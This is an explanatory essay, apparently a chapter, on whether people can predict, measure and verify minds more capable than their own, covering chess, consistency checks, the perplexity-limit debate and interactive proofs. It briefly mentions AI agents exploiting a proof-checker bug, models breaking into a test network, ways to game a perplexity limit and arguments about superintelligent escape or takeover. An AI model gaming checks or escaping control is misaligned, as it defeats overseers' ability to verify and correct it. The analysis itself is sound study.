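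Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up, even without knowing where it started. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. To predict an eclipse, by contrast, astronomers need the positions of the sun and moon and must calculate how they will change over time.

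To predict the outcome of a smarter mind's actions, you need to know its goal. In a comment on the essay, a reader contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the chance that the ball bounces left or right at each point, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result, because you also need to know that he is trying to win. If someone had secretly paid him to lose, his skill would make a loss more certain.

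Evidence of competence usually comes from past success. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of winning the next game after *n* wins in *n* games is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty straight wins would justify about 95 per cent confidence, and 998 would justify 99.9 per cent. But the next game has to resemble the earlier ones. Someone who had seen the Go program KataGo beat 998 professionals in a row could safely have bet on it against another professional, but would probably have lost the same bet against the unusual program that researchers trained to beat it.

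Success also depends on the starting position. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that some positions can't be won, however intelligent the player. In chess, for example, an engine with only its king left can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The article also argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because noise grows and numbers and resources count for more. This is less certain, since a complex game also offers more ways to gain resources, and a better player may find more of them.

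### Solutions nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A chess engine is uncontainable to a novice on the board but easy to contain off it, since the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. An agent can be uncontainable without being more intelligent than us if it searches places that people find hard to search. One program did this to beat the Go engine KataGo, though most amateurs could beat that program.

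In the strong form, we might not recognise the agent's solution even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cool river water through it, but a drawing of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect it to cool anything. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats up and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands, turns cold and absorbs heat from the room. They wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor. If someone switched the machine on, they would notice the cold air at once, so the difficulty is in judging the plan beforehand.

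A chess player, however smart, can't surprise us with a kind of move we didn't know was possible, because we know all the rules. Nobody can search every possible game, but we know that a pawn will never move backwards. If we don't know all the rules of a domain, we can't describe the full range of possible strategies. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, we also can't easily set a low upper limit on how well an agent might do.

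How much we know varies widely between domains. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on LessWrong, says that no mind, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, but turning lead into gold requires reducing the number of protons in each nucleus from 82 to 79. The article's opposite case is human psychology, which is complicated and which we only partly understand. People have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to exploit it. Computer networks are in between, since engineers write the rules but can't foresee everything that follows from them. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two AI models had broken into a test network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in.

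The same article gives a historical argument for expecting more surprises. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen what the 20th would be able to do, and by the same reasoning we are unlikely to be the first generation to know the true laws of nature. But physicists have tested today's laws far more precisely than anyone had tested anything in the 10th century, which partly answers the argument. People who don't know the rules are also liable to overestimate what is possible. Medieval alchemists didn't foresee air conditioning, but they expected to make gold from cheaper metals by means that we now know can't work.

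### When "something we can't imagine" explains too much

The phrase "it could do something we can't imagine" seems to support any claim at all, so on its own it is not a good reason to believe one. For example, it could be used to argue that a superintelligence could escape from any prison and also that it could build a prison from which no mind could escape, even though both can't be true. In each case, the argument is that the superintelligence might find a way that nobody has thought of.

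*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien goals and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence.

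Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away AI systems' friendly behaviour by arguing that developers trained the systems to seem friendly and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Barnett and colleagues compare the approach to theology because it draws conclusions about idealised, extremely powerful beings from long chains of abstract reasoning.

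Vingean uncertainty survives this objection, since you can test the claim that Stockfish will beat you in an evening. But the claim depends on knowing Stockfish's goal, which its programmers set. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the book's website, says that the more intelligent an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering towards. The book also holds that the goals of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict", which weakens the comparison with chess. If so, we can be confident that the AI will achieve its goals without knowing what they are.

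Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that some things, such as energy and computers, are useful for almost any goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a huge alien machine. They might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. We can therefore predict something about an agent without knowing its goal, but only if we also assume that it gathers whatever would help it achieve that goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, does nothing to acquire a faster computer, even though it would play better on one.

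The thought that a better mind might find what we can't imagine is still useful for judging how much to conclude from our own failure to find a way of doing something. Let *p* be our initial probability that such a way exists, and let *f* be the chance that people would have found it by now if it did. After they have searched without success, the probability is *p*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *pf*). The table starts from *p* = 50 per cent.

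| How well people have searched | Chance they would have found a way | Probability that one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Completely, as in noughts and crosses | 100% | 0% |
| Thoroughly | 90% | 9% |
| Hardly at all | 10% | 47% |

If we have searched badly, our failure to find a way to do something is only weak evidence that it can't be done, just as a medieval builder's failure to invent air conditioning was. The probability still doesn't rise above its initial 50 per cent in any row. The limits of our imagination can be a reason not to lower an estimate very much, but we need some other kind of evidence to raise it.

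### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

Known limits help us predict a smarter mind, mostly by showing what it can't do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics let us exclude at least some possibilities. For example, no superintelligence on Earth could send a question to the nearest star beyond the sun and get an answer in less than eight years. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses how chaos also limits what any mind can predict.

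Few of the feats that people hope for or fear from a superintelligence are easy to rule out. Genewein and colleagues warn that the physical and logical limits on any superintelligence don't easily tell us whether it could, for example, cure ageing. These limits are too general: some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be built with finite space and energy, but knowing this doesn't tell us whether a particular medicine is one of them. Nielsen mentions the common assertion that anything the laws of physics allow will become possible, but this goes too far the other way, because building things takes time, energy and materials.

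A prediction about a superintelligence should state the goal it assumes. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggests considering a fairly small number of values that a superintelligence might have and predicting what the world would become under each. This replaces one vague forecast with several conditional ones, such as "if it aims to cure diseases, it will do this". Bostrom expected the values to come from the people who build it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so the probability of each goal needs its own argument.

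A claim that depends on several things going right also needs a separate probability for each. Otherwise, a vivid story can make the whole claim seem more likely than its least likely part.

### Curing type 1 diabetes

The claim that a superintelligence will cure disease is too vague to test. A bounded claim might concern type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that controls blood sugar. One could predict that within ten years of starting work, a superintelligence will have developed a treatment that requires no drugs to suppress the immune system and lets at least nine in ten of the adults who receive it go five years without taking insulin.

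The table divides this into steps, with a second column for a 20-year deadline. Each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers are illustrative, and a specialist would choose better ones.

| Step | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Such a treatment is physically possible | 97% | 97% |
| People give the system this goal and enough laboratories | 90% | 90% |
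| It finds a treatment that passes early tests | 60% | 85% |
| Enough patients receive it five years before the deadline | 60% | 95% |
| It works for nine in ten of them for five years | 50% | 70% |
| All of these | 16% | 49% |

Known limits are mainly relevant to the first step, and in this case they are encouraging. Healthy bodies make their own insulin, and some patients no longer need injections because doctors transplanted insulin-producing cells into them, usually along with giving them immune-suppressing drugs.

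The third step depends more on track record. AI's success in mathematics is only a partial guide, because a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas drugs have to be tested in people, and roughly nine in ten that enter human trials fail. A superintelligence should choose drug candidates better than people do, but nobody knows how much better. This is also the step where it might do something we can't imagine, since biologists are far from knowing all the rules by which cells affect one another.

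That possibility helps much less with the last two steps, because trials on living patients have to run in real time. If the deadline were four years, this claim would have zero probability however intelligent the system was, because no patient could have lived five years after treatment by then.

The essay *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* criticises the promise of quick cures for everything. One reply accepts that a superintelligence couldn't run long human trials in the usual way, but suggests that it could learn from trillions of experiments in tiny laboratories on chips and build nanobots to repair the body. These two suggestions deserve separate probabilities. Chip experiments extend something scientists already do and might well help. The nanobots would have to be possible, buildable and safe, and someone would still have to find out whether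 the repairs last. Curing *all* diseases is harder still, because a single resistant disease would break the promise. If there were 1,000 diseases and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being cured, the chance of curing every one would be about 0.004 per cent. The chance would be higher if one discovery cured many diseases.

Dividing a claim into steps can also mislead. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance of success have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. An estimate should also count alternative routes to the same outcome. If a system tested five treatments at once, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one worked. A superintelligence that could run many projects in parallel would benefit more from alternative routes than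 a human laboratory would.

The ten-year claim can also be proved false early. If no patient has received the treatment after five years, the claim is already false, and its supporters can't defend it by saying that the system may yet do something nobody has imagined.

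## How can people measure an ability greater than their own?

A doctor who sees no difference between two AI systems' plans for treating a rare cancer can't tell which system is more capable, even if one plan is much better. Genewein and colleagues describe this evaluation problem. Tests with an answer key avoid this problem only until the best systems can give the correct answers too, as happened with FrontierMath.

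### A judge who sees only pairs

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the doctor's problem precisely. He describes judges and examinees by what they can't tell apart. For instance, a colour-blind person may put certain reds and greens in one class. Whatever that person says about a colour can depend only on its class.

A judge is given the numbers 1 to 8 but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, 5 from 6 or 7 from 8. The judge sends the examinee a number and asks for it back. A reply is correct if the judge can't tell it from the number sent, so 1 and 2 are both correct replies to 1. Mahran calls this the echo test. The table gives the highest score that each of four examinees can be sure of when the judge tries all eight numbers.

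| Examinee | Numbers it can't tell apart | Score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Finer than the judge | None | 8 |
| Same as the judge | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 8 |
| Coarser than the judge | 1–4, 5–8 | 4 |
| Different from the judge | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 | 5 |

The coarser examinee has to treat 1, 2, 3 and 4 alike. If it always replies 1, the judge accepts that answer for 1 and 2 but rejects it for 3 and 4. Replying at random gives it at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both 1 and 3, and if the judge tries each number five times, the chance of passing every time is below one in 1,000.

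The examinee that distinguishes more finely gets no credit for its extra ability, because the judge can't tell whether a 1 came back as 1 or as 2. A perfect score shows only that the examinee distinguishes at least as finely as the judge. Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade would show more about this ability. Harder questions don't help, because they don't make the judge any better at telling answers apart.

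Failures are also easy to misread. The examinee in the last row loses three points, even though it can tell 1 from 2, which the judge can't, and sorts the numbers into five classes, while the judge sorts them into four. A low score shows a particular weakness, but the examinee may be better than the judge at everything else.

Judges can do better by working together, but only if they miss different things. If the last examinee became a second judge, the two judges together could tell all eight numbers apart. An examinee that sees only pairs would then score 4 instead of 8.

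Even a perfect score doesn't show that the examinee can do anything useful. Mahran points out that a system that only copies its input passes the echo test. A task may require telling two things apart, but that ability alone isn't enough to do it.

### Seeing who won

Suppose the eight numbers are weights in grams. The judge can't feel any difference between 7 grams and 8 grams by hand, but can put the two weights on a balance and see which pan is lower.

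Chess lets people compare players stronger than themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that people can easily see which program won a game, although they can't determine whether each move was right. Two moves that look equally good to a spectator may lead to very different results over 100 games.

This is consistent with Mahran's result. In the echo test the judge reads the reply, and Mahran says that extending the result to replies scored by running them, or by their side effects, requires a further assumption. A game, like a balance, detects finer differences than the person reading it can. So Mahran's result limits what people can measure by inspection, and how much that matters depends on whether the ability has visible outcomes.

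| Ability | Visible outcome | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast software | Whether it works and how long it takes to run | Minutes |
| Playing Go | Who won | Hours |
| Forecasting elections | Who won | Months |
| Choosing medical treatments | How many patients recover | Years |
| Setting a country's economic policy | Growth and jobs, with no identical country for comparison | Decades |
| Weighing fairness against freedom | None that everyone accepts | No end |

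Towards the bottom of the table, human judgement has to do more of the work, and a judge's blind spots matter more.

### Contests between systems

Contests can measure gaps in ability too large to observe directly. If a program is 1,200 Elo points stronger than the human champion, the champion should win about one game in 1,000, and a match long enough to measure that rate would be impractical. But two other programs, 400 and 800 points above the champion, can divide the gap into three steps. The stronger player at each step is favored by about 10 to 1, which a few hundred games can establish. Multiplying the odds for the three steps gives 1,000 to 1.

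The multiplication works only if strength lies on a single scale, and the circle of Go players showed that it does not always do so. Contestants may also share a blind spot that their games never expose, as happened when KataGo trained against itself. In a debate or a negotiation, somebody has to decide who did better, so the measurement is again limited by the judge's ability.

### Problems that one AI sets for another

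Some problems are easier to make than to solve. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 takes a moment, but recovering 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes much longer. One AI system can therefore test another with a problem whose answer the first system knows but couldn't have worked out itself. It can always make the test harder by using longer numbers, though the test measures only one narrow skill.

For a broader comparison, two systems could each write 100 problems, with solutions, for the other to solve. If A solved 90 of B's problems and B solved only 30 of A's, A would probably be the more capable. But a problem can be hard only because it depends on a secret. A could ask B to guess a random ten-digit number, and B would fail however intelligent it was. Someone would have to check that each problem was fair, which might be as hard as judging the answers.

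If a third system marks the answers, its limits affect the result. Mahran cites one study in which replacing the AI judge changed a system's score even though its answers stayed the same. In another, AI judges gave higher marks to systems whose mistakes resembled their own.

### Open problems and results in the world

Long-open problems can show that a system has passed the human level, but they are a poor measure of how far. Nobody knows beforehand how much harder one open problem is than another, and each can be used only once, because later models can read the published solution. If one system solves 32 of 100 problems and its successor solves 10 of the remaining 68, the successor may still be much stronger, because the first system already solved the easiest ones. Any list of open problems is also limited to questions that people have thought to ask.

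Real-world trials can cover more kinds of work. If hospitals assigned patients at random to treatment plans from two AI systems, they could compare the results without understanding either set of plans. But such trials can require many patients. If 90 per cent survived with one system and 92 per cent with the other, the hospitals would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the figures were 99.8 and 99.9 per cent, they would need about 23,500 in each group, even though the better system would halve the number of deaths. No such trial is possible for one-off decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty.

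### Consistency checks

Sometimes people can prove that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, because no team can win without surviving the group stage.

Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game. In 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in a fifth of cases and by more than 0.5 in about 180. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder that reduced its own estimate of its winning chances from 68 per cent to zero.

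Stronger play made these failures rarer but did not eliminate them. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI language models that are now long out of date. They asked each model for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 53 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11 per cent for GPT-4. When GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, it refused 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse.

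A system that passes such checks may still be a bad forecaster. A program that answered "50 per cent" to every question would never contradict itself on a question and its opposite. Fixing one kind of inconsistency also doesn't necessarily fix others. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its failures on that check from 11 to 3 per cent, but its failures on a check of conditional probabilities rose from 59 to 69 per cent.

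In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance, for example, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60p that pays £1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, so consistency can indicate skill before anyone knows the outcomes.

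### Prediction as a measure

People can score predictions without a judge by comparing them with the word or measurement that comes next. The predictor gives each possibility a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one-half and 3 bits for a probability of one-eighth. The total penalty is also the length to which the predictor could compress the data, so a better predictor can compress the data more.

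Scoring predictions can reward insights that the scorer doesn't have. For example, someone who sees no pattern in the digits 8284271247 can only give each possible next digit a one-in-ten chance, which brings a penalty of about 3.3 bits per digit. Someone who recognises the decimals of the square root of 8 can predict the digits that follow with almost no penalty. The scorer can record the difference without knowing anything about square roots.

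Developers use the same kind of penalty to train language models and call its average the loss. Genewein and colleagues say that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of ideal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. If so, a falling loss should be a good sign of increasing intelligence.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using this measure to help limit how far AI may exceed people. *Perplexity* is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 2 means a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so some researchers call it log-perplexity.

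In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that nearly all of modern AI's intelligence comes from training a good predictor, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring AI by an agreed amount. He published figures for OpenAI's models as they were after initial training on text and before any reinforcement learning.

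| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. Toby Ord worries that the sudden change may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little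 test text.

The loss has kept falling, which gives it one great advantage over ordinary tests. Many benchmarks, by contrast, have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most important for measurement is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that combines the results of many tests and is Anthropic's version of one from Epoch AI.

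| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern in Pachocki's data. The loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time.

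Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to a letter that appears in the test. A less obvious version would give Z a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If one in 1,000 pieces of the test text contained a Z, this would add about 0.23 to the average loss, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look like GPT-3.5. Auditors would probably notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones exist.

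He also argues that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, limiting loss, and therefore perplexity, could at most halve the speed of progress.

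The two sides disagree less than this suggests. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had himself named the omission of later training as a problem, along with the difficulties of comparing companies, linking a loss to particular abilities and knowing how low the loss can go. All text is partly unpredictable, so the loss must have a floor above zero. If the floor is 0.65, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is two-thirds of the possible fall, but if it is 0.40, the proportion is less than two-fifths. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as part of a larger agreement, since even an incomplete limit would slow progress.

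But loss fails as a measure of ability on Kaplan's figures, because it ranks o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order. His capability index consists of tests, so unlike loss, it requires people to keep writing harder ones.

### The limits of predicting human text

A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity can be the less accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 51 per cent. The answer it rates as more likely is always right, and its average loss is 0.67. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent on nine questions in ten and 40 per cent on the rest. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

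Genewein and colleagues warn that predicting human-written text stops distinguishing between systems once they are superhuman. Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that lowering a model's loss, its error in predicting text, is equivalent to lasting longer in a test where a judge tries to tell the model's text from a person's. A perfect score would mean writing exactly as people do, including their mistakes. Similarly, a model that predicts the moves of average chess players gets no credit for finding a better move, because the players didn't make it.

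The separation may never disappear completely, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author who has multiplied 83 by 97 can easily write "the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97", but a model that predicts the sentence word by word has to find the factors. Such passages are rare, though. If one piece of text in 10,000 required a superhuman skill, and the skill reduced the loss there by 5, the average loss would fall by only 0.0005. At this year's rate, OpenAI's models improve by that much in just over a day.

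Predicting things that no person wrote, such as the results of new experiments, would avoid this problem. But the scores would depend on how noisy the data was, and no one could score a prediction until the experiment was done.

### Ordinary tasks

All these methods require giving a system something difficult to do. Genewein and colleagues point out that people might fail to recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only ordinary tasks. Suppose an office used one to find an hour when five people were free and to write a polite reply to a complaint. A competent human assistant would also find a free hour, and no better answer is possible. The reply might be better than any the assistant could write, but a manager reading it would probably notice only that it was polite.

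## Can people check, or understand, what a more capable mind produces?

People who can't measure how capable a system is may still be able to judge one of its answers. For example, adding the first few odd numbers gives 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The total is always a square number, and a student can relate to that fact in three different ways.

A student can *know that* the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² because a reliable textbook confirms it. She can *follow each step* of a proof: if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². And she can *grasp why* it holds by drawing a square of dots, where each odd number is the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one.

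People can achieve the first without the second, and the second without the third. With a mind far above the human level, they might often have to settle for the first.

### Checking and finding

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. His audience could check them with one long multiplication, however clever Cole was and whether or not they trusted him.

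Computer scientists call a large class of such questions NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For "Does this Sudoku have a solution?", the evidence is a completed grid. Most experts believe answering some NP questions is far harder than checking the evidence, but nobody has proved it.

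Checking that a problem has no solution is often harder than checking a proposed solution. One completed grid proves that a Sudoku can be solved, but showing that it can't may mean ruling out a huge number of grids. Claims that something is the best possible are hard to check for the same reason. A delivery company can easily confirm that an AI system's route is 500 kilometres long, but it can't easily confirm that there is no shorter route.

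### Questioning an untrusted prover

A weak checker can do much better by asking questions. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for such a checker to confirm that two networks differ, even when it can't see any difference itself.

Two networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose one network links six points in a ring, and another links them in two separate triangles. Every point has two links in both networks, so counting links doesn't tell the networks apart, but no relabelling turns a ring into two triangles. People can see the difference at a glance with six points but not with a million, and no known method is guaranteed to settle the question quickly for every pair of networks.

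A powerful prover claims that two large networks differ. The checker then does the following:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. She scrambles its labels at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. She asks which network she started from.

If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

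No amount of intelligence improves the liar's chances, because the scrambled network contains no information about the coin flip. The checker must keep the flip secret, since a prover who saw it could pass every round. At the end she knows that the networks differ but has learned nothing about how, so she has only the first of the three achievements.

### Shamir's theorem

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with little time and some random numbers can use this kind of questioning to verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. (In technical terms, IP = PSPACE.) One such problem is whether a player can force a win within 100 moves. A program could try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory, but it might need longer than the age of the universe. By questioning an able prover, the checker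 could become almost certain of the answer in a short time.

The proof builds on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, which turns a question into a claim about an enormous sum and then shrinks the sum. For example, let *f* = *x* + 3*y* + 2*xy*. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the four values of *f* are 0, 1, 3 and 6, which add up to 10. Suppose the prover claims the total is 11.

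The checker asks for a formula that gives the sum over *y* alone, for any *x*. The true formula is 4*x* + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 7, which add up to 10 and would expose the lie. The prover has to invent another formula, such as 5*x* + 3, whose values add up to 11. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the formulas almost certainly disagree at a number the checker picks at random. If she picks 100, the false formula gives 503 and the true one gives 403. The prover now has to defend another false claim, about a sum over *y* only. After one more round there is no sum left, and the checker can work out *f* herself.

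With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has about a million billion terms, but the checker needs only 50 rounds. If she picks each number from a billion possibilities, her chance of accepting a false claim about a formula like this one is at most one in 20 million.

The theorem assumes a question with an exact mathematical form and a definite answer. "Will this pension reform leave people better off in 2060?" has no formula for the checker to evaluate at the end. The theorem protects the checker from a dishonest prover, but it assumes that the prover can do the work, which for the hardest questions might be beyond any possible machine, even a superintelligent one.

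### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematicians got an example of easy checking in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The numbers can be complex, which means they may involve the square root of −1. According to the conjecture, if such a rule never gives the same output for two inputs that are close together, it never does so for two distant inputs either.

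On 20 July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a rule with three inputs that does exactly this. He credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, recount. The rule sends all three of these inputs to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0):

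- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Its third formula is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. For the second input, this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required. The other two are longer but also need only school arithmetic. Another short calculation shows that the rule never merges nearby inputs.

Finding the rule was harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that about 1,300 terms have to cancel in that further calculation, while a typical such formula has only 120 numbers to adjust. Even three formulas have far fewer adjustable numbers than there are conditions to meet, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

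Tao's post, which appeared the day after the announcement, includes an explanation based on multiplying simple expressions. If *x* − 1 is multiplied by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), someone who sees only the product can't tell whether the first factor was *x* − 1, *x* − 2 or *x* − 3, so three different inputs give the same output. But someone who already knows that the first factor was close to *x* − 1 can recover it exactly, provided that the other two roots, here 2 and 3, aren't also close to 1. Multiplication can therefore give the same output for inputs that are far apart, but not for inputs that are close together.

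The counterexample refutes the conjecture only if the permitted inputs also form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. With one choice of inputs, they do. Tao can verify this by calculation, but he calls it a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. So people know that the counterexample is right, can follow every step, and understand most of why it works.

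But they don't all want the same kind of explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen started from the formulas and showed that some simple properties explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear. They still regard the numbers in front of those combinations as unexplained.

### What a computer check covers

Few results fit in three lines. For longer ones, mathematicians increasingly rely on a proof assistant such as Lean, a program whose small core, the kernel, accepts a formally written proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to trust the kernel and read the statement of the theorem, but they don't have to read the proof.

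People still have to read the statement of a machine-checked theorem carefully. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a careless statement involving division may be true without meaning what its writer intended. The kernel can also contain a bug, and AI agents have already exploited one in a proof checker. A second checker reduces that risk. Ramos and colleagues verified the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, a different proof assistant, after others had checked it in Lean on the day of the announcement.

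Following every step of a formal proof may take more time than anyone is willing to spend. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had an AI model formalise a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Reading them at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about seven months, and the reader might still have no idea why the result was true.

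### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about equations that each fix the difference between two unknown times on a clock with many hours. He conjectured that even when some choice of times satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies just 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If he is right, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard for many practical problems of scheduling and planning.

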